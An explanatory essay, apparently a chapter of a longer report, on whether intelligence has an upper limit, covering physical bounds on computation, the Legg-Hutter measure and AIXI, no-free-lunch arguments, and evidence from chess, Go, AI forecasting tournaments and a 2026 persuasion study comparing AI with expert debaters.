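Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their fastest signals travel at 100 metres a second. Chips run billions of cycles a second and send signals at about half the speed of light. Chips are around a million times faster on both measures. Cannell thinks the brain is slow because running faster would use more energy. By his figures, a brain-like circuit that uses 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion.

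An animal could not supply 10 megawatts, but that is only about 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Removing the heat would be harder than supplying the power. Cannell calculated that a brain running at the highest of these speeds would become hotter than the surface of the sun, but his formula assumes that it cools only by radiating, as it would in empty space. A critic in the prize discussion pointed out that blood cools brains and that fans or liquids cool chips. Cannell replied that he had meant the figure as a starting point. Still, engineers would probably have to spread such a machine out to cool it, which would make its signals travel further.

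The fastest axons carry a signal 10 centimetres in a millisecond, so the furthest parts of a brain can exchange signals about 1,000 times a second. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses a building 500 metres wide in about 3.3 microseconds, so a single mind that size could exchange signals between its furthest parts about 300,000 times a second. But a chip running at a billion cycles a second completes 3,300 cycles in those 3.3 microseconds, so the machine could use its full speed only for work that its parts can do separately. A machine 150 kilometres wide would take a millisecond to send a signal across, the same as a brain, and one spread over the whole planet would be slower than a brain at any task that needed all its parts at once.

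Today's chips also store most of their data away from the circuits that do the arithmetic, whereas a synapse does both jobs in one place. This makes the chips better suited to running many copies of a brain-sized network than to running one copy very fast. Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU could do as many operations a second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a network of that size. About 1,000 GPUs together could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies of it at roughly human speed, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times as fast, because moving data between memory and processors takes too long.

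Cannell infers that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. This limit depends on the clock rate, so if the hardware could run an artificial brain 300 times faster than a human one, by his reasoning a superintelligence could run that fast too. Vinge's fast but otherwise ordinary mind therefore looks physically possible, though engineers would have to build memory and processing much closer together.

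### The claim that superintelligence needs too much energy

A preprint by two neuroscientists draws a far more pessimistic conclusion from the brain's efficiency. Stiefel and Coggan (2020), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they later revised, argue that a superintelligence made of present-day chips would need more power than any industrial society has. They calculate the requirement with what they call the Erasi equation:

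E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

The estimated power the machine needs is the product of E(brain), f, G and s. E(brain) is the power of a human brain, taken to be 12 watts. The factor f is how many times less efficient chips are than brains, taken to be 2.7 × 10^14. G is the number of people the machine has to match, set at 8 million for those who plan and coordinate human activity. The factor s is how far the machine has to exceed them, set at 3, roughly the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. The result is about 8 × 10^22 watts. A more optimistic version, in which the machine has to surpass only one person and f is a thousand times smaller, gives 10^13 watts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

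The estimate depends almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate brain tissue in molecular detail. One simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, which has 10,000 times as many neurons, then multiply by the slowdown to estimate the power needed for a simulation at natural speed.

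Their arithmetic contains two errors. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, but they multiply by 300,000. They also put the difference in efficiency before adjusting for speed at 900 million, although 2.7 gigawatts is only 225 million times 12 watts. With both figures corrected, f falls to about 6.5 × 10^12. The optimistic version then requires about 230 gigawatts, or a fifth of American capacity. That is still an enormous amount of power, but it no longer supports the claim that any reasonable assumptions require far more than a large country's supply.

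The larger problem is the choice of task. Simulating every ion channel is a very inefficient way to produce thought on a chip, just as long multiplication is a very inefficient use of a brain. A brain that takes one minute to multiply two seven-digit numbers uses 1,200 joules. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, the supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10^18 operations a second on 21 megawatts, or about 1.2 × 10^−11 joules per operation. The brain is about 10^14 times less efficient than Frontier on this task, which is nearly the same ratio that Stiefel and Coggan found in the brain's favour.

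Stiefel and Coggan expect this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation, and that simplified artificial neurons won't be enough. They also don't count success in limited domains, such as writing text, as evidence of equivalent intelligence. But if writing an essay took as much computation as they attribute to a brain, a machine would need gigawatts to do it. Language models write essays and computer programs on hardware that draws kilowatts. Something much simpler than simulated tissue is evidently enough for those tasks, though it may not be enough for others.

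Cannell's estimate for GPUs puts f at about 80. He calculated that 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network could run on about a megawatt if someone knew how to design the network. Each copy would use about a kilowatt, or 80 times a brain's power. At that value of f, surpassing one person by Stiefel and Coggan's margin would take about 3 kilowatts, and surpassing 8 million people would take about 23 gigawatts, the capacity of some 24 data centres the size of Colossus 2. The equation's results therefore range from the power of an electric oven to more than the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The range is this wide because of uncertainty about what intelligence requires a computer to do, which physics alone can't resolve.

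### The bounds of Bremermann and Lloyd

Other physical limits don't depend on temperature or on whether a computer erases its data. Hans Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, derived a maximum rate of computation for a given mass. Matter of mass m contains energy mc², and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can move between distinguishable states. His bound is mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for a kilogram.

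Seth Lloyd (2000) worked out a similar bound in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation*. He used a theorem that a system with energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a fully distinct state. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, and if it occupied one litre it could store about 10^31 bits. To reach that speed, it would have to turn all its mass into energy used for the computation. Its contents would be at around a billion degrees, and nobody knows how to contain or program such a machine.

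A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so its 10^15 synaptic events a second fall about 35 orders of magnitude short of these bounds. Even if each event were worth a million operations, the gap would still be 29 orders of magnitude. The bounds rule out unlimited intelligence in the literal sense, because any machine with finite mass has a maximum speed and memory. But they are much too high to restrict anything engineers might build, and a limit on the number of operations does not by itself limit what well-chosen operations could achieve.

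Without such a choice, though, even these speeds would be too slow for some problems. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's rate for as long as the Earth has existed, would process about 10^92 bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess.

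## Mathematical limits on any intelligent system

Mathematics limits what any mind can achieve, whatever it is made of. Even a computer with unlimited speed and memory could not do everything. Some definitions of intelligence also have a maximum value. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula for it has such a maximum.

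### The Legg-Hutter measure

In their formula, an agent (a person, an animal or a program) takes turns with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A chess match is an environment in this sense, and so is a puzzle or a job. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is always between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments have a small K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

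Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would score 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.006, or about 0.26, while one that earned the full reward of 1 in each would score about 0.41. Even when the sum covers every environment, the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

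The highest attainable score is lower than the total of the weights, because an agent doesn't start out knowing which environment it is in. For example, two environments might look identical at first, but one rewards only agents that go left first and the other only agents that go right first, so no agent can collect the reward in both.

The measure rewards performance across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play chess, would score very low, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

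AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the maximum score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. It then works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring on average and chooses the best. *From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

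Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even if one could, comparing all possible futures would take far too much computation. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. A program could keep revising its estimate of AIXI's next action until it settled on the right one, but there would be no way to tell when it had.

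Real machines could still come close to the maximum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that an agent would score well if it had memorised what AIXI would do for enough steps, because later rewards count for very little. Such a finite list must exist, though nobody knows how to find its entries. If no program can match AIXI exactly, there is always a program that scores higher than any given one, by a margin that shrinks towards zero, so intelligence would have an upper limit but there would be no most intelligent machine.

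The choice of weights affects which agent ranks highest. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. But a difference of only ten bits in program length changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, and AIXI is sure to be the most intelligent agent only if the measure uses the same language as AIXI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the preference for simple ones.

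There is an upper limit regardless of these choices, because any weighted average of scores that can't exceed 1 has one. The limit is partly a result of how Legg and Hutter set up the rewards. We also can't use the formula to work out where humans fall on its scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they leave open how well it would perform in other settings.

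### From noughts and crosses to chess

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter uses games to illustrate a limit on intelligence. If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, the most intelligent behaviour would be to win when possible and never lose. Programs can learn to do this by playing against themselves, and most people can learn it too. Nothing can play better than perfectly, so a computer a million times as fast would play faster but no better.

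Chess has a best strategy too. A player could in theory list every possible game and work backwards from the endings, assuming that each side always picks its best move. This procedure, called minimax search, would find the best move in every position. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 possible games, which is too many to list. A table of positions would be far shorter, because many games pass through the same positions, and Hutter suggests that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player. He doubts that it contains enough for the board game Go, and notes that it is easy to design a game that a computer made from all the matter within our reach could not solve.

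How much room there is to improve on human performance depends on the task. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but they play chess well below the limit, and programs now beat the best of them. The Rubik's cube, where unlimited computation saves about 30 moves, lies somewhere between the two.

Hutter suggests that humans may already be near-optimal overall, though he writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out". His suggestion rests on behaviour that people once called irrational but that turns out to suit a goal the critics had overlooked. This is weak evidence, because one can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour. For example, a gambler who loses his savings at roulette might have been paying for excitement.

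Hutter's doubt rests on a comparison with animals. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that speed alone doesn't explain, and he knows of no good argument that the series should end with us. Like the chimpanzee comparison, this makes more intelligent minds plausible but doesn't show how much more intelligent they could be.

### Bounded on one scale, unbounded on another

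Hutter also shows that the same progress can look limited or unlimited depending on the scale. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, is scored so that perfect play is 1. If successive programs reach 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the gains get smaller, and all later gains can add up to no more than 0.001. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and scores approach infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program that goes from 0.998 to 0.999 seems only slightly more intelligent.

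The philosopher Toby Ord gives a practical version of this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose a machine performs tasks that take an hour each. At 90 percent accuracy it fails about once every 10 hours, at 99 percent once every 100 hours, and at 99.9 percent once every 1,000. If it reached 100 percent, the time between failures would be infinite, but nothing impossible would have happened, because the machine would only have stopped making mistakes at that kind of task.

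Ord compares this to a confusion in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. Ord adds that a widely used measure of AI progress, produced by the research organisation METR, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system fails at it half the time. If that figure became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

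Chess ratings raise the same problem. The model behind the Elo system gives each player a strength. Leaving draws aside, a player with ten times another's strength can expect to win ten games for each loss. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold difference equals 400 points. A program that gains 50 points every year improves at a steady rate in Elo, but its strength grows exponentially, by a third each year. Against one fixed opponent, its share of the points would rise from 91 percent with a 400-point lead to 99 percent at 800 and 99.9 percent at 1,200, so by that measure its progress would almost stop.

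Chess skill has an upper limit, perfect play, even though the Elo scale has none. A perfect player's rating would depend on its results, and it would be finite as long as some opponents occasionally managed a draw.

Ord calls two measures similar if one can grow without limit only when the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar in this sense, but accuracy and time between failures are not. An unlimited rise on one measure is therefore poor evidence that intelligence has no ceiling, and a score that can't exceed 1 is poor evidence that the ceiling is near. Hutter suggests that among very intelligent agents, a tiny advantage on the Legg-Hutter scale might decide which of them survives.

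### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue that no mind can be good at everything. In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, wrote that general intelligence does not exist, because no method of solving problems can do better than chance across all possible problems. He cited the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that a method that does better than others on one class of problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

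Suppose, for example, that a program sees two coin tosses and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three tosses. Whatever the first two tosses are, heads comes next in one sequence and tails in another. Any rule the program follows, whether "predict the same as the last toss" or "predict the opposite", will therefore be right in exactly four of the eight.

The tie depends on counting all eight sequences equally. If the third toss matches the second three times out of four, the first rule is right 75 percent of the time and the second only 25 percent. The Legg-Hutter measure also avoids the tie, because it covers infinitely many environments, which can't all have equal weight, and it gives more weight to the simpler ones.

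Yudkowsky answered Chollet in an essay published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He imagines a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss, after M heads and N tails, as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, the chance is about two thirds. The rule soon predicts well for almost any biased coin. With a fair coin, it settles near one half and does only slightly worse than assuming the coin is fair. Someone who treats every possible sequence of tosses as equally likely would still put the chance of heads at one half after seeing 1,000 heads in a row.

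He then ranks predictors by how many kinds of pattern they can learn. One that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is right only about coins with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The most general is an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, considers every possible program. Each predictor is more general than the one before it in a universe like ours, where the future resembles the past. The future resembles the past on the Moon too, which is why people could work there even though their ancestors never had to.

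The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the theorem trivial and says that citing it to set limits on AI "is not a promising sign". The dismissal is fair, because the theorem applies to lizards and people alike, yet people are better than lizards at a vast range of problems. If the theorem doesn't prevent that difference, it can't prevent a similar one between people and machines. Yudkowsky's ranking is less informative about how large the difference between people and machines could be, since the only predictor he places above humans is one nobody can build.

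### A looser principle of trade-offs

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem's assumptions limit its reach. In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he defends the broader principle that improving a mind for some tasks makes it worse at others. He asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Biologists can define such an organism, but it could not exist, and Hoel thinks a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

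Hoel supports this with research by Julian Togelius, who tested several programs on a range of computer games and found that none did well on all of them. In a later note, Hoel acknowledges that single programs can now do well at several tasks. He expects AI equivalent to a human within his lifetime, but still regards true superintelligence as impossible.

A reply titled *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* grants that no mind can be best at everything. But a machine can be far more capable than people without beating every specialist, as long as it is better than people at the tasks that matter for influencing the world. Hoel's imaginary organism has to pass a much harder test, which humans would also fail.

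According to the reply, the principle also gives machines an advantage. If abilities trade off against each other, a machine could give up many that brains need. Brains have to keep a body alive, avoid infection and manage life in a group, and a designer could devote that capacity to something else. Software can also reconfigure itself between tasks. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person's brain has to settle on one compromise, while a program could favour memory for one task and creativity for the next. That weakens most trade-offs between skills, but not those caused by a shortage of computing power or time.

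The reply's other argument is that human abilities tend to rise and fall together, the pattern that IQ tests rely on. This is less persuasive than it looks, because abilities could correlate across people even if each brain has to sacrifice some of one ability to gain more of another. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, because some people have more money. General differences in health or harmful mutations could produce the same pattern in abilities.

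### Problems that defeat any computer

Some tasks are beyond every machine. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, names two: breaking the laws of physics, and computing something that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules and has unlimited memory.

The standard example of an uncomputable task is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program could always do this correctly. Someone could then use it to write a second program that checks whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. The first program would be wrong about the second, so no such program can exist.

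New physics probably won't make uncomputable problems solvable. Quantum computers solve some problems in far fewer steps, but an ordinary computer can simulate one given enough time. Fox argues that even a machine that exploited entangled black holes could only reduce the work a problem takes. People can't solve uncomputable problems either, so the existence of these problems doesn't show how far humans are from any upper limit on intelligence.

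Some computable problems would also take too long to solve in practice. Suppose a puzzle with n pieces takes 2^n steps to solve, so each extra piece doubles the work. A computer that runs a million times faster can handle only about 20 more pieces in the same time. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest solvable puzzle would gain about 3.3 pieces a year. If each synaptic event counts as one step, going from the human brain's 10^15 events a second to Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer would add only about 119 pieces.

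Many useful problems are easier than this in practice, which weakens the near-ceiling view. A delivery company can use a short route without proof that it is the shortest, and the hardest cases may be rare. A better method can also reduce the 2^n itself. Computer scientists have long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that one standard logic puzzle takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. *From AGI to ASI* lists candidate refutations of it among the recent output of AI systems. If one of them is correct, this limit on all minds is weaker than most experts believed.

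### Chaos and opponents

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow rapidly, which limits how far ahead any forecaster can predict. If the errors doubled every two days, making every measurement 1,000 times more precise would extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. Once the forecaster had a good model, greater intelligence would help little, because the remaining error would come from the data.

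The newsletter writer reggieraye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, goes further and claims that turbulence, ecology and history allow no shortcuts, so that the best anyone can do is list the facts one by one. That is too strong, because engineers who can't predict each swirl of air behind a wing can still predict the average drag well enough to design aircraft. Controlling a system also requires less foresight than predicting it. A pilot who can correct course every second doesn't need to know what the wind will do in an hour. A very intelligent machine might therefore be barely better than people at forecasting a chaotic system but much better at controlling it.

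Other minds can be as hard to predict as the weather. Suppose two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a coin will win half the time on average against any opponent, however intelligent. In practice, people who try to choose at random fall into patterns, so a machine could beat most of them until they started tossing coins. Ord also mentions unbalanced games, in which one side loses even if it plays perfectly. A superintelligence that started a chess game with only a king and a pawn would lose to a competent amateur.

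Limits of this kind leave humans and machines equally unable to do some tasks, but they don't apply to the rest. They are good reasons to reject the idea of an all-powerful mind, which few people in the debate defend. They don't refute the middle claim if there are enough important tasks, such as designing drugs or organising a company, where better thinking still improves results.

### Can humans already understand everything?

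The physicist David Deutsch argues for a different kind of limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. If so, no other mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a chimpanzee's. A machine might think faster or remember more, but we could in principle understand whatever it discovered.

Deutsch's argument draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and that a person with pencil and paper can do the same. But someone could carry out every step of a program without understanding what it was for, so Deutsch also needs the premise that humans are universal in their ability to explain, as well as to compute. An example of Yudkowsky's gives him some support. A person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise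 it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. But that person could learn the physics, which a chimpanzee couldn't do.

Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person doing one step a second without sleep would need about 114,000 years to follow them. An explanation might also have a million connected parts. A human could check any one of them but could not keep enough of them in mind to see how they fit together. Notes and colleagues help, but consulting them takes time.

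Hutter similarly argues that minds at the upper limit of intelligence can differ only in speed and in the information they have. If humans were close to that limit, they could understand a society of machines by recording it and replaying it in slow motion, but he thinks it unlikely that we are so close. And when intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, understanding someone else's discovery is worth much less than making it first. Machines could therefore be far more intelligent in this sense even if Deutsch is right about what humans can understand.

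### Where improvement might stop

Ord lists six levels at which a machine that keeps improving itself, or being improved, might come to a halt:

1. Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would face chaotic systems and unwinnable games.
2. Resources are finite. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
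3. A type of hardware, such as the silicon chip, may run out of room.
4. So may a type of algorithm, such as the neural network.
5. Training data may be missing, especially for skills that people find hard to put into words.
6. Progress may stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that began the process.

The lowest of these levels would limit a particular machine, but only the first limits all minds. Someone could raise the others by inventing a new kind of chip or collecting the missing data, and the next-lowest level would then become the limit. Progress could therefore stall at one of them for a month or a century, and observers at the time might not know which level had caused the stall.

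Diminishing returns also don't necessarily impose a ceiling. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of ability, returns diminish but ability never stops growing. Ord notes that the models economists usually apply to self-improving AI work like this. A plateau requires an obstacle that grows until it cancels further progress. The machine might be approaching perfection at its tasks, or its increasing complexity might make it harder to improve. The second could happen long before it was the best machine possible.

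The simplest model of a plateau is the S-shaped logistic curve. Let A be a machine's ability, K its ceiling, and k its proportional growth rate when A is very small. The proportional growth rate at any moment is k(1 − A/K). For a machine at A = 1, this is 0.99k if the ceiling is 100 and 0.9999k if it is 10,000. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold changes the present growth rate by only 1 percent, which is far too little to detect in the record of AI progress so far.

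## Machines that have passed the best humans

AI's overall growth is a poor guide to where it will stop, but some tasks allow a direct measurement of the minimum distance between human performance and the limit. If a machine does a task better than the best human, the limit for that task is at least as far above human level as the machine is. This minimum rises as machines improve.

### Chess and Go

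IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while computer rating lists put the strongest programs above 3,600. On the Elo scale, a player rated 700 points above an opponent is expected to score about 98 percent. Human and computer ratings aren't strictly comparable, because programs earn theirs by playing other programs. Once a program wins nearly every game against people, those games can no longer measure how much it has improved.

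Handicaps get round this problem, because a program that can give up a pawn and still win is further ahead than one that can't. The blogger Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that when machines first beat the best humans at chess, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the humans back in front, and that it now takes 2.4 pawns. Progress towards the third pawn has been a little slower than towards the first two, but he thinks it is too early to call this a plateau. He estimates that three pawns are worth roughly three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Alexander admits that he knows nothing about chess, so these figures are rough.

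On this measure, the best humans are at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect play. There must be a limit to the handicap a perfect player could overcome. According to an AI model Alexander used, it is probably between three and five pawns, but he couldn't make sense of the model's explanation. Games between programs provide better evidence. The strongest programs draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so organisers often make them start from lopsided openings. We'd expect this many draws if both programs were close to perfect, although two similar programs might also draw because they share blind spots.

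Machines passed the best Go players later and more abruptly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. A year later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. In 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, one of the world's strongest players, a two-stone head start and still won.

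Even so, Go programs were some way from perfect. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best programs. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. A perfect player would have no such weakness, so a program can be far above human level in ordinary play and still be well below the ceiling in Go.

### A prediction about human limits

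In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines are far ahead at chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like it. They attribute the machines' lead to speed, which most work doesn't require. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", mistakes nobody could avoid because chance decides part of the outcome. They believe people are already close to that limit, which is the near-ceiling view applied to particular tasks.

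Unlike most people who hold that view, they make a prediction. They write that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

### Forecasting

Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus come closest to testing the first prediction. In each one, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as forecasting bots, most of which use large language models. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, does the same for ten leading bots, and scores the two teams against each other. A negative score means the humans were more accurate.

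The bots' score fell from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20 by the second quarter of 2025, then jumped to −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a latest score of −0.26, a difference so small that chance could easily have produced it. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

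This comparison uses a trained human team, as Narayanan and Kapoor specified, although the questions also cover subjects such as car deliveries and share offerings. So far the prediction has held, because the bots have caught up without pulling ahead. But bots would also have to pass through near equality on the way to far outperforming humans, so two tournaments with a score difference close to zero can't show whether the bots are levelling off or still improving.

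The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable each year.

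The result that attracted the most attention came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The win is a poor test of the prediction, however, because the cup is open to hundreds of entrants, its human competitors aren't necessarily the world's best, and it doesn't set the AIs against a trained team. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls results of this kind "more like exhibition results" than stringent contests.

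The same forecaster doubts that the bots are near their limit, because some of their faults, such as being unable to read certain web pages, look easy to fix. He also notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of these contests may be between AI alone and people helped by AI.

There is less evidence from elections, the example in the prediction. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 American races on the day before the vote. It used the Brier score, which measures the gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, assuming the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. This shows that skilled people can still beat a market, but the comparison didn't include an AI.

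### How much better could a forecast be?

If the future is mostly unpredictable, machines will stop getting better at predicting it soon after they pass people. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves supports this with a 2010 study he co-wrote. Prediction markets in the study had only 3 percent less error than simple statistical models for American football and 6 percent less for cinema takings. Perhaps little of the remaining error was avoidable.

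Alexander replies that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The amount that skill can improve forecasts evidently varies with the subject. In the football study, the best forecasts improved on always guessing 50 percent by 0.04 on the Brier scale, while the professionals on Metaculus improve on it by 0.13, about three times as much.

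He then tries to estimate the limit of forecasting ability. On his scale, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team between 40 and 50, and a forecaster who is never wrong 100. If the best possible AI improved on humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. If humans were as far from the limit at forecasting as he thinks they are at chess, the best possible AI would score 85.

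These numbers correspond to modest changes in a forecast. Suppose skilled people put the chance of an event at 50 percent, and the event happens. By Alexander's calculation, the AI that scored 56 would on average have said 54 percent, and the one that scored 85 would have said 62 percent. He guessed some of the points on the scale, and each estimate assumes the size of the improvement it is meant to measure. The calculation is useful mainly for distinguishing a machine's advantage over humans from the amount of uncertainty its forecasts remove, which people often confuse. A machine could be far better than any human at forecasting, relative to the differences among humans, and still leave most of the uncertainty in place.

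Tournaments also leave out the kinds of forecast that would help most with decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists conditional questions (what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget?), questions about causes, and forecasts over decades. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested the AIs of the time on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

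### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody was told which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

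The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's agreement, compared with the control group, and how much further the AIs shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

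The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points higher. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

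The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a similar length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

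The experiments show that AI can deliver far more argument than a champion debater in the time available, but not that it argues better line for line. Delivering more argument is still an advantage for anyone trying to change minds by text. AI's lead might be smaller in conversation, because people speak several times faster than the debaters typed.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

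Neither kind of result tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and giving part of £1 to charity is hardly against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, pointing out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. A proper test would ask people to do something they had good reason to refuse, which would be hard to do ethically.

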